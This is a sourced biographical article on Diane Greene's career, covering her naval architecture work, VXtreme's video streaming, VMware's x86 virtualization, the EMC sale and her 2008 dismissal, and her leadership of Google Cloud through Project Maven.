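# Diane Greene: her career at VMware, Google Cloud and MIT

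## Education, naval architecture and first software jobs (1955–1997)

Diane B. Greene (born June 9, 1955, in Annapolis, Maryland) is an American engineer and technology executive. She trained as a mechanical engineer and naval architect, moved into software in the 1980s, and later co-founded three companies. The best known is VMware, which she started with four others in 1998 and led until 2008. She joined Google's board in 2012 and ran the company's cloud business from late 2015 to January 2019. In October 2020 she became chair of the MIT Corporation, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's board of trustees.

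VMware sold software for creating virtual machines, which are computers imitated in software. They let one physical machine run several operating systems at once; in the Computer History Museum's example, a Mac can run Windows this way. At Google, Greene sold cloud computing, which means renting out computing power, storage and software over a network. Both businesses came to depend on enterprise customers, large organisations that buy technology under negotiated contracts and expect security, support and reliability. Companies in this trade often give their size as a run rate, which is yearly revenue estimated by scaling up a recent shorter period. Hackford (2017), in *From Sailboats to Startups*, credits Greene with taking VMware to a run rate of $2 billion, or $500 million a quarter. If revenue is growing fast, the run rate will be well above the company's revenue for the past twelve months.

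### Engineering and naval architecture

Greene's father was an engineer and entrepreneur, and her mother came from a line of Midwestern schoolteachers. In *An Interview with Diane Greene* (2011), recorded for the National Center for Women & Information Technology, she traced her own start to a model bridge she built in high school. It had movable trusses, and she fitted one with a strain gauge, a sensor that measures how much a part deforms under load. She learned only afterwards that this kind of work was engineering.

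Greene attended three undergraduate colleges before earning a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from the University of Vermont in 1976. At Vermont, she and some friends started a women's ice hockey team. In *Look for the ideas that come at you sideways*, a Masters of Scale podcast interview, she cited the team as an early example of her lifelong habit of starting things. She added that she had never had a moment of deciding to create businesses.

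A professor then encouraged her to study naval architecture, the engineering of ships and other marine structures, at MIT. She told graduates of Webb Institute (2024), a college for naval architects, that this encouragement had changed the course of her life. She earned her master's degree in 1978. She also became interested in computer science at MIT, and Hackford traces her curiosity about machine learning (programs that improve from data) to the same years.

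Her first career lasted from MIT until she returned to graduate school in the 1980s. MIT's 2020 notice of her election as chair lists ships, large ocean structures and windsurfers among her designs. The windsurfers came from Windsurfing International, a sailboard maker where she ran engineering, according to the Computer History Museum's *Diane Greene*.

Greene cites two episodes from this period in explaining why she left naval architecture. One of her first projects was a cargo carrier. Designing a hull means recalculating its volume, buoyancy and stability each time the shape changes. Computers had recently begun to take over that arithmetic, but her boss required her to do it by hand, so she quit. Later, at an oil and gas firm in San Francisco, she designed offshore equipment but could not go out to the rigs because they had no quarters for women. Hackford writes that she used the time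 to teach herself to program. *Dreamforce 2017* (2017), a report of an on-stage interview in the trade magazine CRN, describes the job itself as involving a lot of programming in Fortran, a language for scientific calculation. Both versions may be true. Either way, she had become a programmer before she had any formal training in it, and the oil industry, then the largest employer of naval architects, had closed off the part of the work she most wanted to do.

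Greene enrolled at the University of California, Berkeley, for a master's in computer science and concentrated on databases. Short biographies give either 1987 or 1988 as the year she finished. MIT gives 1988, which is better supported. At Berkeley she met Mendel Rosenblum, a fellow graduate student who became her husband and later a co-founder of VMware.

The share of women in computer science was then at a peak it had not regained by 2017. Greene told CRN's audience that she had never understood why until she spent nine hours on a plane next to the feminist writer Gloria Steinem. Steinem told her that gender matters little in a new field because it has no established ways of doing things, and that men take over once money and status arrive. This reminded Greene of the oil industry. Hackford tells the story of the rigs but reports in the same article that Greene had no negative experiences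 of her own as a woman in engineering and technology. Perhaps she had only her software years in mind.

### Sybase, Tandem and Silicon Graphics

Greene described her three jobs as an employee in a 2017 talk to women founders, which the start-up investor Y Combinator published. The first was at Sybase, a database company, where she wrote software for asynchronous input/output. A database keeps most of its records on disk, and in the 1980s a processor could carry out tens of thousands of instructions in the time a single disk read took. Asynchronous input/output lets a program work on another user's query until the data arrive, instead of stopping to wait, so a database with many users completes more work per second. Greene said the change let Sybase beat Oracle, Ingres and every other database company on benchmarks, the industry's standard speed tests, though she did not name the tests or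 give the margins.

Sybase then fired Greene's boss, a woman who ran engineering. Greene considered the firing a mistake and followed her to Tandem Computers, which built machines for banks and other businesses that could not tolerate an outage. Tandem's strength was transaction processing, which ensures that each payment or order goes through either completely or not at all. Greene thought its system was the best in the world, but it was proprietary and tied to Tandem's own platform, while many customers wanted Unix, an operating system available from a range of manufacturers. She helped create a hybrid architecture that gave customers an open Unix environment while still using Tandem for transactions.

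Her third employer was Silicon Graphics (SGI), a maker of graphics computers, where she managed database, video and multimedia projects, according to Tech Monitor. There she developed streaming video, which plays as it arrives instead of after a complete download, for Time Warner's interactive television trial. Interactive television resembled a very large database that served video, because it had to send each household the film it requested, when it requested it, instead of broadcasting one signal to everyone.

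Greene has called the project a precursor to the World Wide Web. It was similarly ambitious, but the web had been public since 1991, before the trial reached any household. She is more credible when she says that many people left the group to start companies, among which she counts the browser maker Netscape. She soon left to start a company herself.

### VXtreme

VXtreme set out to stream video over internet connections with far less bandwidth than Time Warner's cables. CRN's date of 1993 for Greene joining the company is almost certainly wrong. She gave the year as 1995 in the Y Combinator talk, and Streaming Media Blog's *The Early History Of The Streaming Media Industry* (2016) gives the same year. Tech Monitor described VXtreme as a one-year-old start-up when its first product was about to ship, in the autumn of 1996.

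Stanford University licensed the technology exclusively to the company. Greene's several co-founders included Sanjeev Mehrotra, who worked on codecs, the programs that compress and decompress video, according to Microsoft's *Sanjeev Mehrotra*. Another was very probably Anoop Gupta, then a Stanford professor, since Microsoft's *Anoop Gupta* says he founded an early streaming company that Microsoft bought in 1997. Greene became chief executive "by default", according to Hackford.

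The size of the technical problem is easy to work out. VXtreme promised a picture of 160 by 120 pixels at 20 frames a second over a home modem that carried 28,800 bits a second. With 24 bits of colour for each pixel, the uncompressed video needs

$$160 \times 120 \times 24 \times 20 \approx 9.2 \text{ million bits per second,}$$

about 320 times what the modem could carry. The compression therefore had to discard or predict nearly everything, and an ordinary personal computer had to reverse the process fast enough to keep up.

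VXtreme told Tech Monitor that rival methods were of two kinds. The MPEG family compressed well but needed special hardware for encoding, and one compressed file could not easily serve connections of different speeds. Wavelet methods could adapt to the connection but compressed less well and needed more processing power. VXtreme claimed to outperform both using only software, with a 133 MHz Pentium to encode and an older 486-class PC to decode. Its software also adjusted the picture size to the available bandwidth. An early demonstration on Sun Microsystems servers showed how the company envisioned online sales training, with a presenter talking in a video window while slides changed in sync in the browser beside it.

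The product, Web Theater, consisted of server software, a browser plug-in with controls like those of a video recorder, and production tools. Prices started at $2,000. Most of the performance figures come from the company, but one outsider, Brotherton (1997), described watching a Stanford lecture at more than 15 frames a second in *Streaming Video*, a message sent from a Georgia Tech address that February. That is a little below the advertised 20 frames but still remarkable for the time. He wrote that the picture was very good, though not as good as broadcast television, and that it looked exactly the same over a 28.8 modem. Greene later said that the founders had "the whole YouTube vision", but they aimed the product at companies, for uses such as employee training and customer service. Early customers included CNN's websites and General Electric.

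Cisco and the database company Informix invested in VXtreme. By 1997, according to Streaming Media Blog, VXtreme was the main competitor of Progressive Networks, the leader in internet audio and video, which soon renamed itself RealNetworks. Microsoft wanted a place in the same market, so it took a 10 per cent stake in Progressive Networks and bought VXtreme about two weeks later.

Microsoft (1997) announced its purchase of VXtreme on August 5, 1997. MIT's notice wrongly dates the sale to 1995, apparently because MIT confused it with the company's founding. Microsoft's announcement gave no price, but Tech Monitor reported "a rumored $75m" at the time, and Greene has since given the same figure as fact. She also says that the technology became the basis of Microsoft's movie player. That is broadly right, but Microsoft planned to combine VXtreme's work with its own video system in NetShow,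 its streaming software, and had also licensed code from Progressive Networks. It renamed the platform Windows Media in 1999.

Greene was no longer chief executive when the sale went through. Tech Monitor had called her chief executive in its report on the Sun demonstration, but in August 1997 Microsoft quoted Pete Mountanos in that role. Her short biographies correctly say that she co-founded the company and was its chief executive, but they omit the change. She did not mention it in the 2017 talk either, so when and why she gave up the job remains unclear.

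She offered the founders in that audience a comparison with sailboat racing, which she had done since childhood and in which she won a national women's title in 1976. A skipper starts with a plan and revises it as the wind shifts or competitors turn out stronger than expected. Each mark on the course is a milestone at which to judge how the race is going. The skipper has to make each decision when it is due, putting self-doubt aside without losing the ability to question the decision afterwards. She told Masters of Scale much the same thing, and said that racing had trained her to take in information, evaluate it and act on it at once. Above all, she said, the skipper depends on the crew, and even a good skipper cannot be effective with the wrong people in the wrong roles.

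By her account, Greene learned at VXtreme that founders need to be firmly aligned and that a start-up may have a better chance with few of them. She also learned that "no one is indispensable" and that the mix of talents and personalities matters most. She has not said that these remarks refer to her own replacement, and they could as easily refer to someone else. VMware, her next start-up, which she helped fund with money from the VXtreme sale, nonetheless had five founders.

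## Founding, selling and running VMware (1998–2008)

VMware's five founders were Greene, her husband Mendel Rosenblum, Scott Devine, Edouard Bugnion and Ellen Wang. Rosenblum was a computer science professor at Stanford, and Devine and Bugnion were his graduate students. The three had built Disco, a prototype that ran several ordinary operating systems at once on one large multiprocessor computer. *Disco*, their paper on the prototype, explains that it revived an idea popular in the 1970s, the virtual machine monitor, which is a program that divides one computer among several virtual machines. IBM had used the idea to share expensive mainframes among many users. Wang had been at graduate school with Greene at Berkeley and, according to Greene, had written much of the original Unix, presumably meaning Berkeley's version.

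Greene is the main source for the company's early history, and she gave her fullest account to Lyons (2022) in *Building the Elastic Sky at VMware*. She became interested when she heard Rosenblum suggest at a breakfast talk that software could "drive a wedge" between Microsoft's Windows and Intel's processors. Then Bill Gates and two Microsoft colleagues asked to read one of Rosenblum's papers while it was still under blind review. Greene told Masters of Scale that she and Rosenblum responded by filing for a patent.

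Greene at first offered only to help start a company, because she was expecting her second child. The students did not mind, so she stayed on as chief executive and brought the baby to the office. Rosenblum became chief scientist. The students had expected to do well-paid consulting, but Greene wrote a mission statement predicting that the technology would run on every computer.

### Making virtual machines work on x86

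The founders targeted x86, the Intel processor design used in most personal computers and ordinary servers. An operating system normally has full control of its machine, so several cannot share one without a supervising program, called a monitor. The established method was to run each "guest" operating system directly on the processor with reduced privileges. When a guest attempted a privileged operation, such as switching off interrupts (the signals devices send to the processor when they need a response), the processor stopped it and handed control to the monitor, a step called a trap. The monitor then imitated the operation's effect for that virtual machine alone and let the guest continue.

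On x86, some sensitive instructions do not cause a trap. *The Evolution of an x86 Virtual Machine Monitor*, by Agesen, Garthwaite and colleagues, gives the example of `popf`, which loads a set of processor flags, including the one that turns interrupts on or off. The instruction changes every flag when run with full privileges, but with reduced privileges it leaves the interrupt flag unchanged and causes no trap. A guest can therefore try to switch off interrupts without the monitor detecting it, and the monitor will keep delivering them when the guest cannot safely handle them.

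VMware's monitor avoided the problem by translating code as it ran, because interpreting every instruction in software would have been too slow for wide use. Just before part of the guest's kernel (the core of its operating system) ran, the monitor read a block of at most 12 instructions and produced a safe version. It copied most instructions unchanged and replaced the sensitive ones. An instruction to disable interrupts, for example, became one that cleared a flag in the monitor's own record of the virtual processor. The monitor kept the translated block for reuse. Ordinary applications ran directly on the processor because they never have kernel privileges.

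Translation took little time once the method was mature. Agesen and colleagues, all VMware engineers, tested a virtual machine that started Windows XP and immediately shut it down. The monitor translated about 960,000 blocks at 3 microseconds each, which took about 3 seconds of the roughly one-minute run.

Windows took six hours to start on the first version of VMware's software, Greene recalled in Xconomy's *Diane Greene's Advice to Female Entrepreneurs* (2010). The company had not yet spent much, and she considered giving the investors their money back.

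Translation also suited Greene's business plan because it worked with unmodified Windows and Intel processors. She had ruled out any product that required Microsoft or Intel to change theirs, since either company could then have decided whether VMware survived.

### Investors and the first product

Greene first raised money from friends and family, limiting her own contribution to be fair to the other founders. She then wanted outside investors for credibility. The few venture capitalists she approached did not understand the product and wanted to change it, so she turned to people who could judge the engineering. They included Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, and two Stanford computer scientists, David Cheriton and John Hennessy. She secured $300,000 in one conversation. Dell and several banks invested later. Greene told Y Combinator that the founders remained "totally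 in control" because VMware never took venture capital.

She turned down an investment from Intel for the same reason. Intel's engineers at first doubted that VMware had x86 virtualization fully working. After the founders proved that it did, Intel offered to invest, but it wanted rights to VMware's intellectual property and a right of first refusal if the company were for sale. Greene thought accepting would have left her without a company.

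Greene needed a licence from Microsoft to distribute Windows inside a virtual machine. Connectix, a maker of Macintosh software, already packaged Windows with a program that imitated a PC, and Greene argued that VMware deserved the same terms. Microsoft's engineers praised the technology but saw almost no market for it, except perhaps for debugging device drivers, and Greene was happy to be underestimated. The licence also got VMware invited to Microsoft's conferences for hardware manufacturers, the companies she hoped would one day sell VMware's software.

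VMware's goal from the beginning was servers, and one of the graduate students wanted to start with a virtualized web server or a consulting contract. Greene argued for starting with the desktop, because no company would trust its servers to software that might still have bugs. She chose developers who used Linux, a free operating system, as the first customers. Many worked in offices that otherwise used only Microsoft software, so to read their email they needed a second computer or had to restart the one they had. VMware let them run Windows in a window on a Linux machine. They were also technical enough to need little explanation.

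VMware presented the product in February 1999 at DEMO, a conference for new technology. The founders deliberately crashed Windows in a virtual machine, then switched to another window to show that the computer was still running. By Greene's account, 75,000 people downloaded the test version overnight. Companies had to pay for the finished product, but hobbyists could use all of it free by renewing a licence every 30 days. Greene wanted as many people as possible to find its faults before the server version arrived. Fixes could carry over because, according to Agesen and colleagues, all of VMware's products share essentially the same virtual machine monitor.

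### Selling to companies

VMware released two server products in 2001. GSX ran on top of Windows or Linux, while ESX ran directly on the hardware and performed better. Greene considered ESX the superior product, but so few people noticed it that the company launched it twice. She had designed it for edge computing, which places servers close to their users, with the internet company Akamai in mind as a customer, but Akamai lost interest after the dot-com crash.

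The crash also gave VMware its best argument. Companies had shown little interest in saving money on servers during the boom, and the early customers were mostly science professors. Now businesses were looking for savings, and several of VMware's biggest customers were bankrupt. Moving the work of several underused servers onto one, as virtual machines, is called server consolidation. Greene said that most servers used less than 20 per cent of their capacity and that VMware's customers replaced between three and ten with one. Five servers running at 15 per cent, for example, would together need

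$$5 \times 15\% = 75\%$$

of one equal machine, leaving a quarter of it for busy periods and for the monitor's own work. Ten such servers would need 150 per cent, so replacing ten with one requires either quieter servers or a larger machine.

IBM needed to sell large servers, but Rich Oehler, a senior IBM engineer, told Greene that customers saw little use for them because each could run only one operating system, and applications sharing that system interfered with one another. VMware's software could run many separate virtual machines on such a server. Oehler advised her to find an advocate inside IBM and introduced her to one, Bob Stevens. Winning IBM over took more than a year, partly because its hardware division had never resold software and had to change its rules.

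IBM's lawyers then stopped the deal just before it was signed. ESX used a Linux kernel to start up, and Linux is licensed under the GPL, which can require companies to publish the source code of software they build on it. The lawyers feared that reselling ESX would bring IBM's own software under the GPL. Greene asked whether IBM's independent resellers could sell it instead, and the lawyers agreed. IBM invited her to give the keynote speech at its conference for those resellers and let VMware train them. She said that in many ways this launched the company.

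The resellers had good reason to take part because VMware's software encouraged customers to buy larger servers. The software cost little compared with those servers and the storage that went with them.

Greene had been pursuing Dell, Compaq and Hewlett-Packard at the same time, with less success. She announced a "premier" programme for hardware partners, with formal requirements such as named sales and support contacts and quarterly reviews. All the manufacturers joined, although she admitted to Lyons that her team barely understood the terms it was writing.

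VMware also built tools to make the sale easier. One measured how busy a customer's servers were and produced a report that usually showed how many the customer could do without. Another copied everything on a physical machine into a virtual one, so customers didn't have to reinstall their software. In her Y Combinator talk, Greene used the second tool to illustrate her main lesson from VMware, that a major innovation has to fit into the way people already work. At first, nobody used VMotion, which moved a running virtual machine to another computer without interrupting it. VMware bundled it with ESX and sent staff to teach customers what it was for, and Greene says it became indispensable.

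VMware had more than 5,000 corporate customers and a million registered users by October 2002, according to The Wall Street Transcript (2002). By then, Microsoft had changed its mind about the market. It tried to buy VMware when the company had about 100 employees, and when its representatives told Greene they could build the same product with about 20 people, she told them to try. Microsoft later bought Connectix, but by Greene's account it took years to produce a serious competitor.

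### The sale to EMC and the stock market listing

EMC, a large maker of data storage equipment, agreed to buy VMware in December 2003 and completed the purchase in January 2004. Hackford gives the price as $635 million, while Masters of Scale gives $625 million. According to Greene, VMware was on track for $100 million in revenue and more than doubling each year.

Greene later described the sale as probably her biggest mistake. She told Y Combinator in 2017 that her co-founders had wanted to sell and she had felt it would be selfish to refuse, although she now thinks they would have thanked her for refusing. No venture capitalist was in a position to force the sale. She also said she was glad in the end to have left VMware, because it gave her several years at home with her children before she went back to running a large business, this time at Google.

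Greene stayed on as chief executive under EMC, and VMware kept its name and products. Its independence mattered commercially because several of the hardware manufacturers that sold its software competed with EMC in storage. Greene held a company-wide meeting every Friday as VMware grew from about 20 employees to thousands. She told Xconomy that her most important achievement was a culture in which every employee understood why their work mattered, but that she wished she had introduced training earlier.

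EMC (2007) announced in February of that year that it would list about 10 per cent of VMware on the stock market and had no intention of giving up the rest. In VMware's *Amendment No.6 to Form S-1* (2007), a draft of the prospectus, the company offered 33 million shares. They were new shares, so the proceeds went to VMware and not to EMC. VMware (2007) set the price at $29 on August 13, and the underwriting banks exercised their option to buy another 4.95 million. The listing therefore raised

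$$37.95 \text{ million} \times \$29 \approx \$1.1 \text{ billion}$$

before fees. Trading began the next day at around $52, and the shares closed at $51, which valued the company at $19.1 billion. That was 30 times what EMC had paid less than four years before. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *VMware in $1.1 Billion IPO; Largest Tech IPO Since 2004*, no technology company had raised more in a listing since Google.

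Cleary Gottlieb, the underwriters' law firm, put EMC's remaining stake at about 90 per cent, while reports from 2008 put it at 85 per cent. Separate investments by Intel and Cisco probably account for most of the difference. In July 2007, Intel announced that it would invest $218.5 million (Intel, 2007). At $23 a share (Lashinsky, 2007), that bought 9.5 million shares, or about 2.5 per cent of VMware.

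### Dismissal in July 2008

VMware gave Greene notice on July 7, 2008, and announced her departure the next morning. The company's *Form 8-K* (2008), filed with the US securities regulator, classed this as termination "without Cause", which normally means the employer is not alleging misconduct. Some later accounts wrongly say she quit or stepped down. The board gave no reason in its press release. Joe Tucci, VMware's chairman and EMC's chief executive, thanked her for guiding the company's creation and praised her successor, Paul Maritz. Maritz had spent 14 years at Microsoft, where he managed the development of Windows 95, and had joined EMC that February when it bought his start-up, Pi.

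At the end of the same press release, VMware warned that its 2008 revenue would grow "modestly below" the 50 per cent it had forecast. The shares fell 24.4 per cent that day, from $53.19 to $40.19, after touching $36.51. Investors received both pieces of news at once, so the fall does not measure how much they valued Greene. The shares had also been dropping for months and were already 57 per cent below their record of $124, reached the previous October.

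Two weeks later VMware forecast revenue growth of 42 to 45 per cent for 2008. The shortfall was between $65 million and $105 million, based on 2007 revenue of $1.3 billion. Revenue for April to June, Greene's last full quarter, was $456 million, up about 54 per cent from a year earlier. That is an annual run rate of $1.8 billion, slightly below the $2 billion Hackford credits her with.

Tucci explained the decision to Reuters, saying that the board wanted someone with more operational experience for VMware's next stage of growth, as reported in CRN's *EMC's Tucci*. He blamed the economy for the lower forecast. In the Boston Globe's *VMware's CEO quit after rejecting a job switch, chairman says* (2008), he denied any friction with Greene and said that the board had wanted her "very badly" to stay in a different and very significant role. BusinessWeek, as quoted by Howarth on VMware's user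 forum, reported him saying that she could even have designed the job herself. She declined the role, which none of these reports specifies.

Outside analysts saw a dispute over control. Greene had said publicly that she wanted VMware to separate from EMC at some point, and she reportedly disagreed with Tucci about how to run the company and structure deals, according to Redmondmag's *Management, Strategy Conflicts May Be Behind Greene Exit* (2008). In InternetNews' *VMware to Undergo Major Strategy Shift*, Rachel Chalmers of the 451 Group described years of "bad blood," and Carl Howe of the Yankee Group said he had never believed EMC bought Pi for its product, which implies that EMC wanted Maritz.

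Other details come only from anonymous sources. A VMware manager told the International Herald Tribune that the board fired Greene after she refused to resign or take another post (*EMC replaces the chief and co-founder of VMware*, 2008). The New York Times reported that her relations with the directors had cooled over the previous year (excerpted in HPCwire's *At VMware, a Firing Is Still Reverberating*, 2008). According to its sources, Tucci took her aside on July 7, just after she had made a special presentation to the board.

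The dispute over independence is the more convincing explanation. Slower growth is a weak reason to remove a founder when it is still more than 40 per cent, and EMC had ruled out the separation that Greene wanted. Tucci may still have been sincere about operational experience, since VMware had grown to more than 100,000 customers and Microsoft was entering its market. Greene did not give her version of the dispute in her later interviews with Y Combinator, Masters of Scale and Lyons, but she advised founders in 2017 to choose a board that helps them and does not need managing. Before the sale, she had picked VMware's directors herself and brought them lists of her worries instead of slides. According to BusinessWeek, six of the eight directors were EMC employees or EMC board members by the time she was dismissed.

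Greene remained on the payroll until August 6. Later that month, VMware paid her $400,000 to settle any claims under her employment agreement, as it disclosed in a second Form 8-K. The agreement had set her salary and target bonus at $750,000 a year each, but executives who left mid-year received no bonus. Tucci had hoped Rosenblum would stay as chief scientist, but Rosenblum resigned in September. By then the shares were trading at about $35, according to Xconomy's *New York Times Looks Under VMware's Hood*, and three more senior executives were leaving.

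Greene and Rosenblum shared the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Entrepreneur Award in 2011 for creating a virtualization platform. In 2018 the US National Academy of Engineering elected her a member for helping turn virtualization from a concept into an industry.

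## Google: the board seat, Bebop and the cloud business (2012–2019)

Google appointed Greene to its board and audit committee on January 12, 2012. According to International Business Times' *Google Names VMware Co-Founder to Board*, her seat had been empty since 2009, when Arthur Levinson, the former head of the biotechnology company Genentech, gave it up after US regulators began looking into the directors that Google and Apple shared. Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, praised her "brilliant technical mind" in a statement quoted in The Next Web's *VMware Co-founder Diane Greene added to Google's Board of Directors* (2012).

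Google owned one of the largest collections of computers in the world but used it almost entirely for its own services. Greene told Lyons (2022), in *Diane Greene, Part 2*, that as a director she pushed the company to sell that infrastructure to others. Google already offered App Engine, which ran a customer's program and handled nearly everything else, but the customer had to accept Google's way of doing things. That suited the messaging company Snapchat, then Google's largest cloud customer, but made App Engine harder to sell to a bank with decades of existing software.

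Greene was helping Google find someone to run its cloud business, and its executives kept asking her to do it herself. A candidate she thought very good nearly took the job but backed out. Google then bought her start-up, Bebop, and she took the job. She remembers having been a director for about five years by then, but she had served just under four.

### Bebop

Greene started Bebop after failing to persuade anyone else to pursue the idea, Hackford writes. MIT dates the company to 2012, while Hackford, reporting on an interview with Greene, dates it to 2013. Company filings support MIT's date. Greene became Bebop's chief executive in December 2012, according to a proxy statement to shareholders from Google's parent company, Alphabet (2016).

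Bebop kept its product secret. In a filing about the purchase, Alphabet (2015) called it an "enterprise application platform", a set of tools for writing and running business software. Darrow (2015), in *Google Names Diane Greene to Lead Its Cloud Business*, cited a trademark application for software to manage human resources, benefits and training. Bebop may have intended to build this software on the platform. Google later used the Bebop team's work in Hire, a recruiting product it launched in 2017 and closed in 2020.

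Google announced its purchase of Bebop on November 19, 2015, and completed it on December 17. *Google Paid $380 Million for Diane Greene's Startup* (Primack, 2016) reports that the price was $380 million in Alphabet shares. Alphabet's proxy statement gives $411.6 million in shares and cash, but that includes payments to people who had to stay at Google to collect them. Bebop had 76 investors, according to CIO's *The pretty penny Google paid to recruit Diane Greene*, and Primack reports that they included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

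Greene exchanged seven million Bebop shares for 200,729 Alphabet shares worth $148.6 million, according to an SEC filing reported by 9to5Google. That was 39 per cent of the $380 million Google paid for Bebop. Her husband, Mendel Rosenblum, was also an employee and shareholder of Bebop, and the proxy statement lists the couple's combined proceeds as $157.1 million. They said they would give all of it to a donor-advised fund. Donors to such a fund cannot take the money back, but they can recommend which charities receive it and when. For joining Google, Greene separately received a stock award of $42.8 million in early 2016, which 9to5Google reported would vest each quarter through 2019.

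The purchase created a conflict of interest because Greene ran Bebop and sat on Alphabet's board. Alphabet's rules required its audit committee to review any such deal and decide whether it was in the shareholders' interests. Greene, who was a member of that committee, stayed out of all board and committee discussions of the purchase and of the terms on which Google would employ her and Rosenblum. The independent directors concluded that the terms were fair and comparable to those between unrelated parties, but they published no valuation that would let outsiders check this. The lead independent director, John Hennessy, had been an early investor in VMware, although that did not affect his independence under the stock exchange's rules.

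Greene left the audit committee when she became a Google employee. She kept her board seat, but Alphabet no longer counted her as an independent director.

The price makes more sense as the cost of hiring Greene and her team than as the value of a company with no product on sale. Her account supports this, since the purchase followed directly from the failed search for someone to run the cloud business.

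### The business she took over

Greene told Lyons that Google had cloud engineers but no enterprise division. The salespeople belonged to the advertising business and the marketers to the company's general marketing department. She also said that no enterprise customer was running its everyday operations on Google's cloud. Her account describes the infrastructure business better than Google as a whole, which already had a unit, Google for Work, that sold email and office software to companies.

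Soon after Greene arrived, Google nearly lost Snapchat, its biggest cloud customer, because its cloud service had no audit logs, which record who did what on a system and when. Without them, a company cannot properly investigate a security breach or satisfy its auditors. Greene also said the service lacked "user keys", presumably encryption keys that customers control, and that its networking and storage did not work the way large companies needed.

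The contracts were another obstacle. Google had written them to protect itself and for consumers, who accept standard terms with a click. Greene called it absurd to give JP Morgan or Goldman Sachs the same terms. The finances were unfamiliar too. Cloud customers pay each month for what they use, so revenue builds slowly as new customers join each year, while the costs of winning and supporting them come early.

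Google's culture did not help. Greene said its staff found spending time with customers boring. She had enjoyed it at VMware and already knew how to do it.

### One division and a new way of selling

Before she accepted the job, Greene insisted that Google put everything under one division, which combined Google for Work, Google Cloud Platform (the infrastructure business), Google Apps, and the business versions of Chrome and Android. Urs Hölzle, Google's eighth employee and the head of its technical infrastructure, reported to her. Greene recalled her head of engineering, evidently Hölzle, saying that he was working almost harder than in Google's first days.

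Greene's team added the missing security and storage features and renamed Google Apps "G Suite". She argued that the work would also help consumers, because most of it made the same systems safer and more reliable. Google bought Apigee, which helped companies connect their software, and Kaggle, a website for data scientists.

Greene brought in many new leaders. One, who had built VMware's professional services group, built Google's first, whose staff helped customers install and adapt what they bought. She organised sales by industry because a hospital, a manufacturer and a media company need different things, and gave each industry its own head. She also set up an office of the CTO, staffed by former chief technology officers of other companies. They could explain to a customer's executives what moving to the cloud would involve before the detailed technical work began.

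At VMware, Greene had usually met a customer's chief architect, and sometimes the finance chief if the savings were large enough. At Google she often met the chief executive, because moving to the cloud affected the whole company's strategy. She took Google Cloud to the World Economic Forum in Davos for the same reason. She also took part in individual deals. Anirban Kundu, chief technology officer of the note-taking company Evernote, told The Information that a technical problem nearly ended six months of negotiations, and that Greene's involvement was a big reason Evernote chose Google.

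Google had strong AI research groups, but its cloud division had no AI group of its own. Greene recruited Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known for her work on image recognition, to lead one. When Li returned to Stanford, Greene hired Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. In the *2016 Google Annual Report*, Alphabet told shareholders that Greene's division was doing "a fabulous job" of making its machine learning hardware and software available to everyone.

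Greene says she made a mistake in these years by moving so fast with her own division that she spent too little time explaining its business to the rest of Google. If she had explained it more, she told Lyons, the legal and finance departments would have understood it better and her proposed acquisitions would have made more sense to her colleagues. She believes the division could have grown much faster. ITPro's *A retrospective on Diane Greene's tenure as Google Cloud CEO* offers some support for her account. It reports that her salespeople increasingly joined the advertising and maps teams to sell cloud services alongside their products, which frustrated the heads of those departments.

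### Revenue and market share

Greene told Lyons that Google Cloud's run rate grew from about $1 billion to $8 billion in three years, but Google first reported the $8 billion figure in July 2019, six months after she left.

Few figures were public while she was there. In February 2018, Google said its cloud business had brought in $1 billion in a quarter for the first time, which is a run rate of $4 billion. It disclosed no further sales figures before she announced her departure, according to Vanian (2018), in *Google Cloud CEO Diane Greene Is Stepping Down*. Alphabet began reporting the division's revenue separately in February 2020 and included figures for earlier years. Revenue was $4.1 billion in 2017 and $5.8 billion in 2018, an increase of 44 per cent. For the last three months of 2018, Greene's final full quarter, it was $1.709 billion, which gives a run rate of

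$$\$1.709 \text{ billion} \times 4 \approx \$6.8 \text{ billion.}$$

Her figure is therefore about $1.2 billion too high for the date she left. Her starting figure is harder to check because Alphabet's published numbers go back only to 2017. Greene said that Google Apps was not part of the cloud business when she arrived, but the later totals include it as G Suite. If her $1 billion starting figure excluded it, some of the growth came from moving an existing product into the division.

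In her farewell blog post, Greene said Google Cloud had begun with only two significant customers and a collection of start-ups. ITPro names the two as Snapchat and Spotify. By 2018, Google Cloud's customers also included HSBC, Verizon, Disney and Target.

Google remained far behind its rivals, and Amazon had a head start of almost ten years. ITPro gives Google's market share in 2015 as a little over 4 per cent, against 31 per cent for Amazon, 9 per cent for Microsoft and 7 per cent for IBM. For 2018 it gives Google 3 per cent, Amazon 41.5 per cent and Microsoft 29.4 per cent. The 2018 figures are based on the number of applications that customers were running, so they are not comparable with the 2015 figures.

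Industry analyst Maribel Lopez said in Axios' *Diane Greene steps down as Google's cloud chief* that Google, Microsoft and IBM all had a chance at second place in the cloud market when Greene joined, and that Microsoft appeared to have taken it by the time she left. Lopez credited Google with about 14,000 customers and strong AI, but said it needed to win more of the "mundane workloads", the routine computing that makes up most of a company's needs.

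In July 2017, Greene said she wanted Google to lead the cloud market by 2022. Google still ranked third in 2022, with about a tenth of the market compared with about a third for Amazon, according to estimates by Synergy Research Group.

### Project Maven and the AI principles

In September 2017, Google signed an 18-month contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google supplied software that helped analysts detect and identify objects in the images. The contract was part of Greene's push to sell cloud services to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

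More than 4,600 employees signed a petition to cancel the contract and at least 13 resigned, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018). Many of Google's top AI researchers feared the contract was a first step towards lethal uses. Executives who defended it said the software did non-offensive work and would help save lives. That defence was narrow, because some drones rely on this kind of analysis to find people to attack, according to Bend Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018).

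Greene told staff the Maven deal was worth $9 million, according to The Washington Times (2018). Leaked emails put it at up to $15 million and showed a Google official expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Some executives also hoped it would help Google win JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions. Greene's figure may have been correct for the existing work, but it did little to explain why Google wanted the contract.

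On June 1, 2018, she told cloud staff that the contract would end in March 2019 with "no follow-on". She reportedly conceded that the backlash had driven the decision. She also said Google would soon publish principles for its use of AI, and she later told Lyons that she had been very involved in developing them. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published them on June 7. They ruled out weapons but allowed other military work. Google dropped out of the JEDI competition that October, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with the principles.

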